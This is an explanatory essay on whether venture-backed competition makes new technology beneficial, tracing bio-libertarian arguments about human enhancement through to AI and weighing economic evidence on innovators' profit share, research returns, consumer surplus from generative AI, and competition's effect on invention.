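# Does market competition make new technology beneficial? The Silicon Valley model, from human enhancement to AI

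## What is the Silicon Valley model, and why do bio-libertarians trust it?

In the Silicon Valley model of developing new technology, someone founds a company around an invention, sells shares in it to venture capitalists, and spends their money on getting a product to as many users as possible quickly. Venture capitalists invest in young companies, expecting a few large successes to pay for many failures. The model is named after the region south of San Francisco where it grew up around chip and computer makers. Companies have since used it to build search engines, social networks, gene tests and chatbots.

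People have long disagreed about whether the model also makes new technology good for the public. Optimists expect competing start-ups to turn inventions into cheap, useful products that spread, while pessimists expect them to release products too early and leave other people to bear the harms. Bio-libertarians are optimists who hold that adults may modify their bodies and reproduce as they choose, and that markets rather than states should mainly develop the technology for doing so. They made the optimistic case early and with little hedging, about technologies that go into the body. A leading investor later made a very similar case for artificial intelligence.

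### From laboratory to stock market

Google, for example, began as university research. In the 1990s two Stanford doctoral students, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, developed a way to rank web pages by the links pointing to them. They founded a company in 1998, and Stanford licensed the method to it in return for shares. Private investors supplied the first money, including a cheque for $100,000, and in 1999 two venture capital firms put in $25 million. The search page was free to use, and the company gathered users before it worked out how to earn serious money from advertising. In 2004 it listed on the stock market, which let the early investors sell their shares.

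The other common ending is a sale to a bigger firm. Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion in 2012. The futurist David Wood uses this case in *Four political futures* (2015) to show how few people can now build something so valuable.

Investors in such a company make most of their money when it is sold or goes public, and a venture fund typically has about ten years to reach that point. The model therefore favors fast growth, and a firm that grows slowly can disappoint its backers even if it is a sound business.

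Medicine only partly follows the Silicon Valley model. Genentech, a gene-splicing company founded in 1976, went public in 1980, two years before American regulators approved human insulin made with its methods. A drug company can raise money before its drug is proven, but it cannot sell the drug until a public agency has judged it safe and effective. Most software has never needed such approval, and some bio-libertarians would like to remove the requirement for medicine too.

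### The argument from bodies to markets

No single author sets out the bio-libertarian argument in full, but the main texts supply its parts, and it goes roughly like this:

1. Adults have a right over their own bodies, including a right to alter them and to decide how to have children.
2. Knowledge of what people want, and of how to make it, lies scattered across millions of heads, and no planner can collect it.
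3. In a free market a firm profits only by giving buyers something they value more than the price.
4. Prices fall as products spread, so a luxury for the rich ends up within most people's reach.

Therefore private firms selling to willing buyers should develop the technologies of enhancement, and the state should do little beyond preventing force and fraud.

The claim about rights is moral, so someone could still accept it even if markets performed badly. The other three claims are about how economies work, and evidence can count against them. Writers on this subject often switch between the two kinds of claim, for example by answering a doubt about prices with an argument about liberty.

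The American philosopher Robert Nozick contributed the best-known image, the "genetic supermarket". He held that the only legitimate state is one that confines itself to protecting life, liberty, property and contract, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* summarises it. In a footnote to *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which Peter Singer quotes at the head of *Shopping at the Genetic Supermarket*, Nozick remarked that biologists tend to ask what sorts of person there should be and who will control the process. He suggested that they might instead run a genetic supermarket, filling the orders of prospective parents "within certain moral limits". He liked that nobody would centrally decide the future of the species. His point is about power, and he does not argue in that passage that parents would choose well or that the supermarket would be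 cheap.

The economics came from Max More, the philosopher who ran the Extropy Institute, an early group of transhumanists (people who want to use technology to overcome human biological limits). In *Order Without Orderers* (1991), More distinguished constructed orders, such as a car or a company's legal structure, from spontaneous orders that nobody designed, such as a language. He counted the market as a spontaneous order. A planner who wanted to replace it would need to know what every producer knows, and much of that is tacit. An entrepreneur, for example, may be unable to explain how she deals with her customers. Official statistics arrive late and are then revised. A market doesn't need anyone to gather all this knowledge, because prices move whenever someone with local knowledge buys or sells, and other people can respond without knowing the reason. People who are better at supplying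 what others want earn more.

More noted, as his successors sometimes do not, that a spontaneous order depends on its rules, which in a market are property rights. The rules matter because an order can emerge without a designer and still be bad for those who live in it, as More's own example of biological evolution shows. He treats evolution as one of the main cases of spontaneous order, yet his essay opens with the wish to become something more than what "mindless nature" has produced.

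A system of property rights also has to deal with externalities, which economists define as costs or benefits that fall on people who are not party to a sale. If a household buys a wood stove and the smoke drifts into the neighbours' bedroom, neither the household nor the stove shop had to consider that harm. More covers the problem in one sentence, saying that external costs such as pollution "should be internalized by the consistent application of private property rights", which means that whoever causes the damage should have to pay for it. This could work with one chimney and one neighbour, but it is much harder when the harm is slight, delayed, or spread over millions of people who cannot tell which firm caused it. The essay does not explain how to handle that case.

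Five years later, More applied this argument in *The Extropian Principles* (1996), writing that Extropians "vigorously resist" those who use the state's force to impose their judgments of what is safe and effective in self-experimentation. This position would rule out compulsory drug approval, at least for people experimenting on themselves.

He was not dogmatic about markets, though. In a reply on the Extropian mailing list, he conceded that free markets may not choose the best result and claimed only that they do better than any other known system. He added that he saw no way to determine what a good result is except through the free choices of people contracting with one another. This takes back much of the concession, because if free contracts define a good result, no survey or accident record could show that a market in enhancement had gone wrong. In a message to the list in October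 1998, More announced that he was dropping "any talk of markets as fundamental" from the Principles. The revised text replaced "Spontaneous Order" with "Open Society". He still thought markets were usually the best arrangement, but he now treated them as a means to freedom and experimentation, and would accept even a moneyless system that preserved both.

### Bailey's case, and his quarrel with democracy

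Ronald Bailey, the science writer for the libertarian magazine Reason, made the most developed version of the argument in *The Case for Enhancing People*, a 2011 essay in The New Atlantis. He begins with flourishing, arguing that people will choose enhancements they expect to help them or their children, even though they know they may be wrong.

An argument that starts from owning one's own body is harder to apply to children, because a parent who picks an embryo's genes is deciding for somebody else. Bailey replies that nobody consented to the genes they have, and that we may presume a child's consent to general advantages such as a stronger immune system or a better memory. This reply is persuasive for disease resistance, but less so for traits on which reasonable people differ, which a genetic supermarket would also sell.

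Bailey considers the objection that longevity treatments would bankrupt the country. Suppose they cost $15,000 a year, about what HIV drugs cost when he wrote. Treating 80 million older Americans would cost $1.2 trillion a year, but that is under 1 percent of the $128 trillion American economy that one forecast he cites predicts for 2077. He also expects prices to drop, as he thought HIV drugs would, to under $300 a year once they went off patent. This is a good example, but it supports a narrower claim than he needs. A patent is a monopoly that the state grants for a fixed term, and the price falls when the term ends and rivals may copy the drug. Until then, the seller may have a strong reason to keep the price high. Wood thinks the point about falling costs is fair, but quotes the chief executive of the drug company Bayer saying that it had developed one medicine for "western patients who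 can afford it", and not for Indians.

Bailey's deeper reason for trusting markets is that people are bad at foresight. In Reason's *Transhumanism and Libertarianism Are Entirely Compatible* he quotes the economist Friedrich Hayek, for whom freedom mattered most "where our ignorance is greatest", and concludes that nearly all progress has come from trial, error and correction. The New Atlantis essay makes the same argument but adds that enhancements will probably arrive in increments, so there will be many chances to correct course. The argument depends on this condition, because trial and error works well only when errors are small, show up soon and can be undone. Bailey asserts that errors in enhancement will be like this. He is probably right about a pill that a person can stop taking. It is less certain for a change that passes to one's descendants, although he expects later generations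 to have better tools for repairing it.

Even if nobody can foresee the results, Bailey opposes letting voters decide how much risk to run. In *Transhumanism and the Limits of Democracy*, a workshop paper that Reason published in 2009, he accuses transhumanists on the left of "fetishizing democratic decision-making over the protection of minority rights". He argues that technologies of birth and death touch on the meaning of life, and that liberal societies keep such questions, like religious ones, out of majority control. As evidence, he cites the laws for the forced sterilisation of the "unfit" that some thirty American states passed from 1907 onwards. By the 1960s officials had sterilised about 66,000 people.

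He also tells the story of the Whitakers, a Sheffield family whose son Charlie had a rare anaemia and needed a blood transfusion every three weeks. In 2002 they asked the British fertility regulator for permission to select an embryo whose tissue would match Charlie's. The regulator refused on ethical grounds, so the family went to the United States. Their son James was born in 2003, and doctors transplanted stem cells from his umbilical cord into Charlie. Six years later both boys were reportedly well. Bailey concludes, in the words of a later note on Reason's site, that his fellow Americans "should not get to vote on what enhancements I might want".

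The Whitaker case is strong evidence against letting a committee's moral opinions override a family's, but it is a weak argument against regulation in general, because the regulator never said the procedure was unsafe. In his essay, Bailey also borrows from the philosopher Allen Buchanan the idea that enhancements would benefit people who never bought them, since a cleverer population gets more done together. But if benefits to outsiders count in favour of enhancement, harms to outsiders must count against it, and the decision to enhance is then no longer purely private.

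### Allies and opponents

Many people accept the right over one's body without going nearly as far as Bailey. The transhumanist writer George Dvorsky comes closest to his view. In *Limits to the Biolibertarian Impulse* (2009), he affirms that informed adults may modify their minds and bodies and reproduce as they see fit, and he wants market forces to drive development. But he also calls the technologies "far too powerful to be left to unchecked market forces", citing unproven drugs and irresponsible fertility clinics. He concludes that the state must ensure products are safe, effective and accessible, but does not say who should pay for access.

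James Hughes, a sociologist at Trinity College in Connecticut, does say. He is a technoprogressive, meaning someone who welcomes enhancement but wants democratic governments to regulate it and share out its benefits. His earlier essay *Democratic Transhumanism 2.0* took from the economist Amartya Sen the view that real freedom requires health care, education and less inequality. On that view a legal right to buy an enhancement is worth little to a person who cannot pay. The programme in *TechnoProgressive Biopolitics and Human Enhancement* (2009) follows from this:

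- public insurance would cover any treatment, therapy or enhancement, that yields enough healthy life per dollar;
- the government would pay for research into ageing;
- patent law would narrow, above all for human genes;
- regulators would judge safety and efficacy and leave morality alone.

Bailey could agree with the part of the last item about morality, and the Whitakers could have had their embryo test under it. Hughes also shares some of Bailey's dislike of bans, because the rich can fly to a country without them and the poor cannot. His position isn't marginal. He reports survey evidence that, among self-described transhumanists, progressives outnumber libertarians two to one.

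Marcy Darnovsky, of the Center for Genetics and Society in Berkeley, opposes much of the enterprise. In *Moral Questions of an Altogether Different Kind* (2010), she argues that human biotechnologies should be subject to democratic governance and that safety is too narrow a test. She points to European bans on reproductive cloning and inheritable genetic modification as proof that democracies can legislate on such questions. Her most telling example is commercial surrogacy in India, a market that already existed. Clinics recruited poor rural women, housed them in dormitories and bound them by contracts that some could not read. One woman and her husband together made at most $1.45 a day from scrap metal, and she would receive $5,500 for a successful pregnancy.

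A bio-libertarian reads those figures as more than ten years' income, freely accepted, while Darnovsky thinks only desperation makes the bargain attractive. Both descriptions fit the facts, but the two sides disagree about whether consent under such conditions is enough to show that a trade is good. The claim that firms profit only by serving buyers doesn't resolve this, because the surrogate is not the buyer.

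Darnovsky had also answered Bailey directly in *Libertarians Diss Democracy* (2009), where she observed that the minority whose rights concerned him was the transhumanists themselves. She paired him with Peter Thiel, the co-founder of PayPal, who by then linked libertarian philosophy with Silicon Valley money. Thiel had written that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible, and he had given $3.5 million to an anti-ageing foundation.

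A different criticism applies to the most famous debate in this field. Francis Fukuyama, in *Our Posthuman Future*, wanted strict regulation of biotechnology, while Gregory Stock, in *Redesigning Humans*, wanted light regulation. According to this criticism, both took market liberalism for granted, arguing over how tightly to restrain sellers and hardly considering purposes for research that no market would pursue. The criticism also has some force against Bailey and Dvorsky, but less against Hughes, whose programme includes public money for research as well as public provision.

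### The same expectation reaches AI

In October 2023 Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the early web company Netscape and of the venture capital firm a16z, published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. Much of it would have been familiar to a reader of *Extropy* in 1991. Andreessen calls markets a "discovery machine". Drawing on Hayek's knowledge problem, he argues that central planning always fails because the people with the relevant knowledge are those close to the buyer. He also argues that a sale happens only if it benefits both sides, and that falling prices amount to a pay rise for everyone who buys.

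Andreessen also cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the creators of a technology capture only about 2 percent of its economic value, while the rest goes to society. A large part of the rest is consumer surplus, the value buyers get from a product beyond the price they pay. Someone who would have paid $30 for an umbrella but buys it for $10 has a consumer surplus of $20. The 2 percent figure describes how the gains are divided between producers and everyone else, and doesn't measure harm to people outside the sale.

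Andreessen drops the appeal to a right over one's own body. More and Bailey defended people who wanted to take risks with themselves, which limited their argument to risks people chose. An AI system that a company releases to hundreds of millions of users can also affect people who never chose to use it. Andreessen replaces the right with something closer to a duty. He writes that AI can save lives, so any deceleration "will cost lives", and he calls deaths that a withheld AI could have prevented "a form of murder". He does not weigh these against deaths that an AI might cause. As a venture capitalist, he has an obvious interest in the conclusion, though that does not make it false. David Meyer's response in Fortune the next day was headlined *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*.

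### Four claims to keep apart

"Competition makes technology beneficial" bundles together several claims, and a person can believe some of them without the rest.

One claim, about invention, is that rival start-ups produce more new technology than public laboratories or large established firms would, and that it is the kind of technology people need. More's argument about dispersed knowledge supports this claim, which is strongest where buyers know what they want and can pay for it.

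Another claim is that products spread to most people as prices fall, and that users rather than owners get most of the value. Bailey and Andreessen think this happens by itself, given time, but Hughes doubts that it happens without public provision.

The claim about harm is that sellers have sufficient reason to avoid hurting people, including people who never bought anything. The strength of that reason depends largely on the liability share, the fraction of a product's harm that its maker has to pay for. If a faulty washing machine floods a flat and does $10,000 of damage, and the manufacturer pays $4,000, its liability share is 40 percent. More's principle of restitution would set the share at 100 percent. Real courts may impose a much smaller share, especially when victims cannot prove who injured them.

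Finally, Bailey's trial and error requires products to arrive slowly enough for people to notice a mistake before the next one is released. Competition may push companies to move faster than that because of first-mover advantage, the lasting gain in customers, data or reputation from releasing before rivals. The first café to open beside a new railway station picks up the regular commuters and keeps many of them after a better café opens across the road. Both owners therefore have a reason to open before their kitchens are quite ready, even if both would have preferred another month to prepare.

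## How much of the value of a new technology reaches the public?

The optimists' strongest evidence is for the claim that users, rather than owners, get most of the value of a new technology. Economists using several different approaches have repeatedly found that innovating companies keep only a small part of the value they create.

### The inventor's share

Andreessen's figure of about 2 percent comes from Nordhaus's *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004). Schumpeterian profits are what a firm earns from an innovation beyond the normal return on the money it invested and the risk it took. Company accounts don't separate these profits from other earnings, so Nordhaus had to infer them.

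When firms learn to make the same goods with less labour and capital, their costs fall. If the innovators can keep the gain, prices stay about the same and profit margins widen. If they can't, competition pushes prices down along with costs, and margins hardly change. Nordhaus could therefore estimate "appropriability", the share of the total gain that innovators capture in the first year, from how strongly margins respond to productivity.

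He compared the margins of American nonfarm businesses from 1948 to 2001 with the growth in output that extra labour and capital could not explain. Margins rose only slightly when productivity grew faster. His estimates of the first-year share ranged from about 6 to 10 percent, depending on how he set up the calculation, and he took 7 percent as his central figure.

The innovator's share of the value then shrinks as patents expire, rivals copy the idea and better products appear. Nordhaus tried to estimate how fast it shrinks from the same data, but got implausible results. He instead assumed a rate of 20 percent a year, which fits the evidence on how long owners renew their patents.

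Suppose, for example, that a furniture maker finds a way to produce a $100 chair for $90, and that people buy a million such chairs a year. The full saving is $10 a chair. With a perfect patent the inventor could charge $99.99 and keep nearly all of it. With Nordhaus's average figures, the inventor keeps 70 cents in the first year and a fifth less in each year after that:

| Year | Inventor keeps, per chair | Price | Buyer saves |
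|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.70 | $90.70 | $9.30 |
| 2 | $0.56 | $90.56 | $9.44 |
| 5 | $0.29 | $90.29 | $9.71 |
| 10 | $0.09 | $90.09 | $9.91 |

The inventor's profit fades, but the $10 saving continues every year. To compare them, we convert future money into today's money. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, the inventor's profits are worth about $2.6 million and the whole saving is worth $110 million, so the inventor's share is 2.3 percent.

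Nordhaus made this calculation for the whole non-farm business sector, allowing for 3 percent economic growth, and got a share of 2.2 percent. His other estimates ranged from 1.3 to 3.3 percent. Adding the same growth to the chair example would lower its share to about 1.8 percent, so the exact decimal is unimportant.

The assumed rate of erosion has little effect on total profits from innovation, which stay at a little over half a percent of output whether profits erode by 10 or 40 percent a year. Nordhaus's first-year share does change, dropping to between 1.5 and 5 percent at the lower rate and rising to between 14 and 21 percent at the higher one. These figures include only extra profits. Founders' salaries and an ordinary return for investors count as costs, so companies receive more than 2 cents of each dollar of value in the everyday sense.

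### Returns to research

Other economists have studied how one firm's research spending affects other firms. The research can help firms working on similar technology, because they can learn from it. It can also help the firm take customers from a competitor, so that part of its profit is the competitor's loss. If this "business stealing" were the larger effect, companies might be doing too much research.

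Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated the benefits that a firm's research brings to other firms from the business it takes from rivals. They did this by measuring how much firms overlapped in the technologies they patented and in the markets where they sold. A chip designer and a maker of medical scanners, for instance, might hold similar patents without competing for customers. Because a boom in a field could raise every firm's research and productivity together, they also used changes in federal and state tax breaks, which made research cheaper for some firms than for others. They found that the benefits to other firms outweighed the business stealing, and that the social return to research was at least twice the private return.

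*Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2019) extended the data to 2015 and the sample to 1,985 listed American firms. It estimated that additional research earned a return of 58 percent for society and 14 percent for the firm that paid for it. This ratio of about four to one is far less lopsided than Nordhaus's result, but the two don't conflict, because Nordhaus leaves out normal profits and the 14 percent includes them.

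In the 2013 results, smaller firms' research had lower social returns because they tended to work in technological niches. This finding may not apply to start-ups, since the sample consisted of companies listed on the stock market, and even the small ones were well past the stage at which venture capitalists usually invest.

Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, estimate the return on research for the economy as a whole. They imagine that the United States stops all research for one year and then resumes the same projects. The country saves a year's research spending, about 2.7 percent of GDP. But every later advance arrives a year late, so income is about 1.8 percent lower in each future year than it would have been. At a discount rate of 5 percent, that permanent loss is worth 1.8 ÷ 0.05, or 36 percent of a year's GDP. Dividing 36 by 2.7 gives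 $13.30 of benefit for each dollar of research.

This calculation credits research with all growth in income per person, which is generous. Jones and Summers therefore try harsher assumptions:

- If the benefits take ten years to arrive, the return falls to $8.10.
- If firms must also buy new equipment to use the new ideas, and the cost of that equipment counts too, it falls to between $4 and $5.30.

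A conservative estimate is about $5. Counting longer lives, or quality improvements that inflation statistics miss, could raise it to $10 or even $20.

Even $5 is a high return. But it is better evidence for research than for the Silicon Valley model, because the 2.7 percent includes research in universities and government laboratories, and the method cannot show which spending produced the benefit. Venture capital, by comparison, has averaged less than 0.3 percent of American GDP since 1995.

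### What AI is worth to its users

Generative AI's value is hard to measure with the usual statistics because so many people use it for free. GDP records what people pay, so a free chatbot that saves someone an hour a week barely appears in it. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) estimated the consumer surplus from generative AI by asking users how much they would have to be paid to stop using it.

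Their survey asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for one month, starting the next morning, in exchange for a sum drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The share of people who refuse at each amount gives a demand curve, and the area under that curve is the average value per user. Some of the same economists had developed this approach in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being* (2018). People who give up a paid product also stop paying for it, so their answers should already take the price into account.

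In March 2026 the average value per user was $124.50 a month. Multiplying this by 115 million users and twelve months gives a surplus of $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in July 2025. The latest update to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the surplus at $183 billion in July 2026. The growth since March came from new users, as the value per user fell slightly.

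The value users placed on AI varied widely around the average. Half of the users in March would have given up AI for a month for about $11, while 12 percent refused even $500. A minority of enthusiasts therefore accounts for most of the total. The estimate could be too low, because the calculation caps everyone's value at $500. It could also be too high, because nobody in the survey had to give anything up, and people may answer differently when they do.

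Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the $172 billion with $14.2 billion in revenue and conclude that consumers capture most of the gains. That is probably right, but the ratio is rough because the revenue figure is a 2025 forecast of worldwide consumer spending and leaves out sales to businesses. Collis and Brynjolfsson, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), had earlier compared $97 billion of American surplus in 2024 with about $7 billion of American revenue.

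Today's low prices may also be temporary, since AI companies may follow Google in gathering users first and seeking profits later. If investors are covering the cost of free chatbots, they are funding part of the surplus that users receive, and they will eventually want a return.

### Does a small profit share mean that markets work well?

It's tempting to go from "companies keep 2 percent" to "the public gets a good deal". There are several problems with this step.

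The 2 percent figure is an average across very different innovations. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary of Nordhaus's paper, contrasts weather forecasting, where the knowledge is public and nobody can charge much for it, with pharmaceuticals, where a strong patent may let the producer capture a large fraction of the gain. The average could therefore be a poor guide to any one industry, including AI.

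The data also end in 2001. Nordhaus expected internet companies to keep even less of the gains than older firms, because information is cheap to copy and imitators arrive quickly. He calculated that capturing 7 percent of the gains from a productivity boom would justify a $410 billion rise in their market value, whereas investors had added nearly $6 trillion between 1995 and 2000. He gave the example of the encyclopaedia, which had once required a large staff of scholars and was becoming almost free. He was right about encyclopaedias, but Google listed its shares the year his paper came out and has dominated web search ever since. An assumption that profits erode by 20 percent a year doesn't fit such a company very well. If AI developers can hold on to their users and data in the same way, they may keep much more than 2 percent of the gains.

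A more basic problem is that a small profit share discourages invention. Suppose a project costs $1 million and would bring society $3 million, of which the firm would receive $800,000. The project is worth doing, but the firm will turn it down. This is why Lucking and colleagues read their numbers as a sign of substantial underinvestment and a case for government support. The public's large share, which optimists cite as proof that markets serve the public, is therefore also evidence that markets, left alone, do too little research.

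Finally, Nordhaus's method cannot measure harm that has no price. If the cheaper chair needs a glue that poisons a river, productivity in chair-making still rises and chairs still get cheaper. The invention is still good for society overall if the damage to people downstream amounts to $5 a chair, but it does more harm than good if the damage is $20. The estimate of the inventor's share would be the same in both cases.

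Jones and Summers's calculation has a similar gap because it relies on GDP. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab points out that accidents and pollution can increase GDP, since people spend money on repairs and cleanup. The AI survey avoids that problem but asks users only about their own access. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that they don't count effects such as "digital addiction" or the loss of expertise.

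None of this shows that the unpriced harms of new technology are large. Those harms would have to be enormous to cancel out the gains since 1948, and the rise in life expectancy makes that hard to believe. The averages are much less reassuring about a single new product, which could easily be an exception. They also make it harder to decide what share of the harm a firm should be liable for, because a firm that keeps little of the benefit from its product may not develop it if it has to pay for all of the harm.

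### How soon do poorer people benefit?

Bailey and Andreessen expect falling prices to bring new products to nearly everyone in time. AI is a good example of how fast this can happen. In surveys by Bick, Blandin and Deming, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues use for their user numbers, the share of American adults using generative AI rose from 45 percent in August 2024 to 56 percent in November 2025. Three-quarters of the users in the March 2026 survey had no paid subscription, and richer users valued the tools only slightly more than poorer ones. The March results are encouraging, but they cover only people who already use AI in one rich country and don't show whether poorer people are equally likely to start.

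HIV drugs, Bailey's own example of falling prices, spread much more slowly. Combination treatment began to save large numbers of lives in rich countries in 1996. At the end of 2003, the World Health Organization estimated that about 100,000 of the 4.4 million people in sub-Saharan Africa who needed it were receiving it. The drugs at first cost more than $10,000 a year. In 2001 the Indian manufacturer Cipla, which Indian patent law allowed to copy them, offered a combination for $350 a year. Competition brought down the price, as Bailey would expect, but it came from companies that copied the drugs and that patents kept out of other markets. Even at the lower price, most patients depended on governments and foreign donors to pay.

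A drug that will be cheap in ten years doesn't help someone who needs it now. Buchanan, Cole and Keohane (2009), in *Justice in the Diffusion of Innovation*, argue that slow spread can be unjust even when nobody's life is at stake. They accept that technology often reduces inequality. Cheap calculators help people who are bad at arithmetic, and mobile phones help poor people organise and trade. But they imagine enhancements that let people work together in new and very productive ways. If most people had these enhancements, those without them might be unable to take part in the best jobs and most important institutions. They would be "the newly disabled", much as a wheelchair user is disabled by a building without ramps. This could happen even if the enhancements had made people richer on average.

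Buchanan, Cole and Keohane blame monopoly pricing under patents for much of the delay in new technology reaching the public. They propose an international institute that could authorise other firms to make a product that was spreading too slowly. The institute would first warn the patent holder in private, then in public. If the product still spread too slowly, the institute could license it to competitors in particular countries for perhaps one to ten years. It would act only where competition was likely to help, since some inventions spread slowly because they aren't very useful. Licensing would also do little where people lacked the clinics or nurses needed to provide the product.

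The hardest part is deciding what to pay the patent holder. If the institute paid nothing, firms would have less reason to develop products for poor countries, which are the products it would most often license. If it paid the full monopoly value, the public would be funding the high prices the institute was meant to end. Buchanan, Cole and Keohane want a payment in between. They admit that paying less than the monopoly price could somewhat discourage innovation, and suggest offsetting this with subsidies for promising drugs. If firms already do too little research, as Lucking and colleagues estimate, those subsidies would be essential. Without them, poor patients might get existing drugs sooner but see fewer new ones developed.

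## Does competition produce more invention, and of the kinds people need?

Firms that keep only a few percent of the value they create need some reason to invent. The economist Joseph Schumpeter thought the reason was market power. He argued in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) that if rivals could copy a new product at once, its price would fall to the cost of making it, and the inventor would never earn back the cost of the research. A firm that expects to have the market to itself for a few years can earn it back, and a large firm can fund research from its own profits. On this view, competition lowers prices now but leads to fewer new products later.

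Bio-libertarians expected competition to produce more invention, and of the kinds people need. But some of the people closest to the Silicon Valley model side with Schumpeter. The investor Peter Thiel argued in *Zero to One* (2014) that founders should aim for a monopoly, because fierce competition keeps firms from planning far ahead.

### Who gains more from a better product?

Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962, contrary to Schumpeter, that a monopolist has less incentive to invent than an outsider. Suppose one company sells the only drug for a certain condition and makes $60 million a year from it. A much better drug would make $100 million a year for whoever sold it. The company would gain only $40 million a year by developing it, because the new drug would replace the old one. An outsider with no drug of its own to replace would gain the full $100 million. If developing the drug costs the equivalent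 of $70 million a year, the outsider will go ahead and the monopolist won't.

Arrow's comparison assumes that the newcomer takes the whole market. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed in 1982 that a smaller improvement can reverse the result. Suppose the new drug is only slightly better and would earn a lone seller $70 million a year. If an outsider launches it, both drugs stay on sale and a price war leaves each company with $20 million a year, which is the outsider's gain from the invention. The established company makes $70 million a year if it invents the drug first and $20 million if it doesn't, so it will spend up to $50 million a year to win. Only $10 million of that reflects the better drug, and the other $40 million is the value of keeping a rival out.

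Theory therefore can't settle whether competition helps. In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) studied 311 firms in 17 industries, all listed on the London Stock Exchange, between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited, and competition by how thin an industry's profit margins were.

They found that patenting followed an inverted U, rising as competition increased, peaking where margins were about 5 percent, and then falling. On their preferred estimates, an industry would produce a little over a third fewer weighted patents with margins of 10 percent than at the peak, and about 30 percent fewer with margins of 1 percent.

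A successful invention can weaken competition by putting the inventor ahead, which would distort the comparison. Aghion and colleagues therefore used changes in competition caused by government policy, such as the Thatcher privatisations, the European single market and rulings against anti-competitive conduct. They found nearly the same curve relating competition to invention.

In their explanation, the effect of competition depends on how close the rivals are. Suppose two equally good firms earn $10 million each, and a firm that pulled ahead would earn $14 million. An invention that puts one ahead is then worth $4 million. Now suppose a trade barrier is removed and price-cutting reduces equal rivals' earnings to $4 million each, but a firm with a better product could still earn $13 million. The invention is now worth $9 million because it lets the firm avoid most of the losses from price-cutting.

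In another industry, one firm has fallen behind the leader and earns $1 million. Before the barrier came down, catching up would have raised its earnings by $9 million. Afterwards, catching up would raise them by only $3 million, because the two firms would then be in a price war. Competition therefore reduces this firm's incentive to invent, even though it increases the incentive for equal rivals.

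The level of competition also changes the mix of industries. When competition is weak, equally matched firms have little reason to try to get ahead, so they stay level, and most industries would invent more if competition increased. When competition is fierce, one firm soon gets ahead and the others have little reason to catch up.

Later research on this curve is mixed. *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation* (Griffith and Van Reenen, 2021) lists supporting results from South Africa, Switzerland, the Netherlands and France. But Hashmi found that competition was associated with less innovation in American data, while Beneito and colleagues found that it was associated with more in Spain. Correa argued that the original result came from a badly specified model. He found that competition was associated with more innovation until 1982, when the United States set up a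 new court for patent appeals, but he found no relationship after that.

Griffith and Van Reenen conclude that the inverted U "has held up reasonably well", but that the relationship between competition and innovation is more often positive than negative. Griffith co-wrote the 2005 paper, so a reader might discount the first conclusion. The second matters more for policy, though the evidence from individual cases is mixed. Innovation rose substantially after the American government broke up the telephone monopoly AT&T. But a study of prosecuted American cartels found more innovation while the cartels were operating, apparently because their members had more money for research, as Schumpeter would have expected.

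### Is some market power good for AI?

*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) applies the inverted U to AI developers. It describes a market in which about four companies build the most capable models at great expense, and a larger group catches up within about six months, often giving its models away. OpenAI spent more than $100 million training GPT-4, the best language model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a better one for just over $5 million, though that figure leaves out the research that made the model possible.

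The leaders can therefore charge monopoly prices only for what free models can't yet do, and only for a short time. Goldstein and Salib think this may be close to the best possible arrangement, because temporary profits reward the companies that advance the technology and the followers soon force them to advance again. Prices for the leading models have also fallen. OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025 at $10 per million input tokens (the chunks of text a model reads), and in August it released a more capable successor, GPT-5, at $1.25.

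They conclude that even if AI turns out to be a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two, governments should probably do nothing about it for now. They particularly oppose treating a developer as a regulated utility, because a regulator would have to decide what better AI should look like when even leading researchers disagree. They would rather let many companies make large bets, even though most would fail.

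This is a reasonable case against breaking up AI developers today, but the inverted U supports it less than they suggest. Using the curve requires knowing which side of the peak an industry is on. Aghion and colleagues located the peak using the margins of British firms decades ago. Nobody knows where it would lie for AI developers, which are losing money because they invest so heavily in the next model. Griffith and Van Reenen argue that the curve does not justify lax policy towards firms with market power. They think more competition risks reducing innovation only where competition is already intense, and that this range is smaller than earlier theory implied.

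Arrow's argument suggests another reading of the same facts, because he considered a temporary monopoly closer to competition than to monopoly if newcomers could displace it. If he was right, the followers deserve much of the credit for the results that Goldstein and Salib admire, and governments have good reason to stop the leaders from buying the followers. Goldstein and Salib set catastrophic risk aside as unrelated to market power, although in some models of AI races each additional competitor makes a disaster more likely.

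### What a venture fund can afford to back

Patent counts don't show whether the inventions are the ones people most need. Under the Silicon Valley model, that depends a good deal on the arithmetic of a venture fund. Take a fund of $100 million that puts $5 million into each of 20 companies and has ten years to return the money. A good result might look like this:

| Number of companies | What happens | Fund receives |
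|---|---|---|
| 12 | Fail completely | $0 |
| 5 | Return the original stake | $25 million |
| 2 | Return 5 times the stake | $50 million |
| 1 | Returns 45 times the stake | $225 million |

The fund has tripled its money, a return of about 12 percent a year before fees. But three-quarters of the proceeds came from one company. Without it, the investors would have got back $75 million of their $100 million.

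If the fund owns 15 percent of that company when it sells, the company has to be worth $1.5 billion. Nobody knows at the start which of the 20 it will be, so the managers look for businesses that could each plausibly get that big. A hospital-bed maker that is almost certain to be worth $50 million in ten years is a sound business, but the fund's share would be worth only $7.5 million.

Investors also need more money back the longer they wait. An investor who wants 20 percent a year on $5 million needs $8.6 million back after three years, but $133 million after eighteen. A product that needs eighteen years of trials would have to return about fifteen times as much as one that needs three, and a ten-year fund would close long before the results came in.

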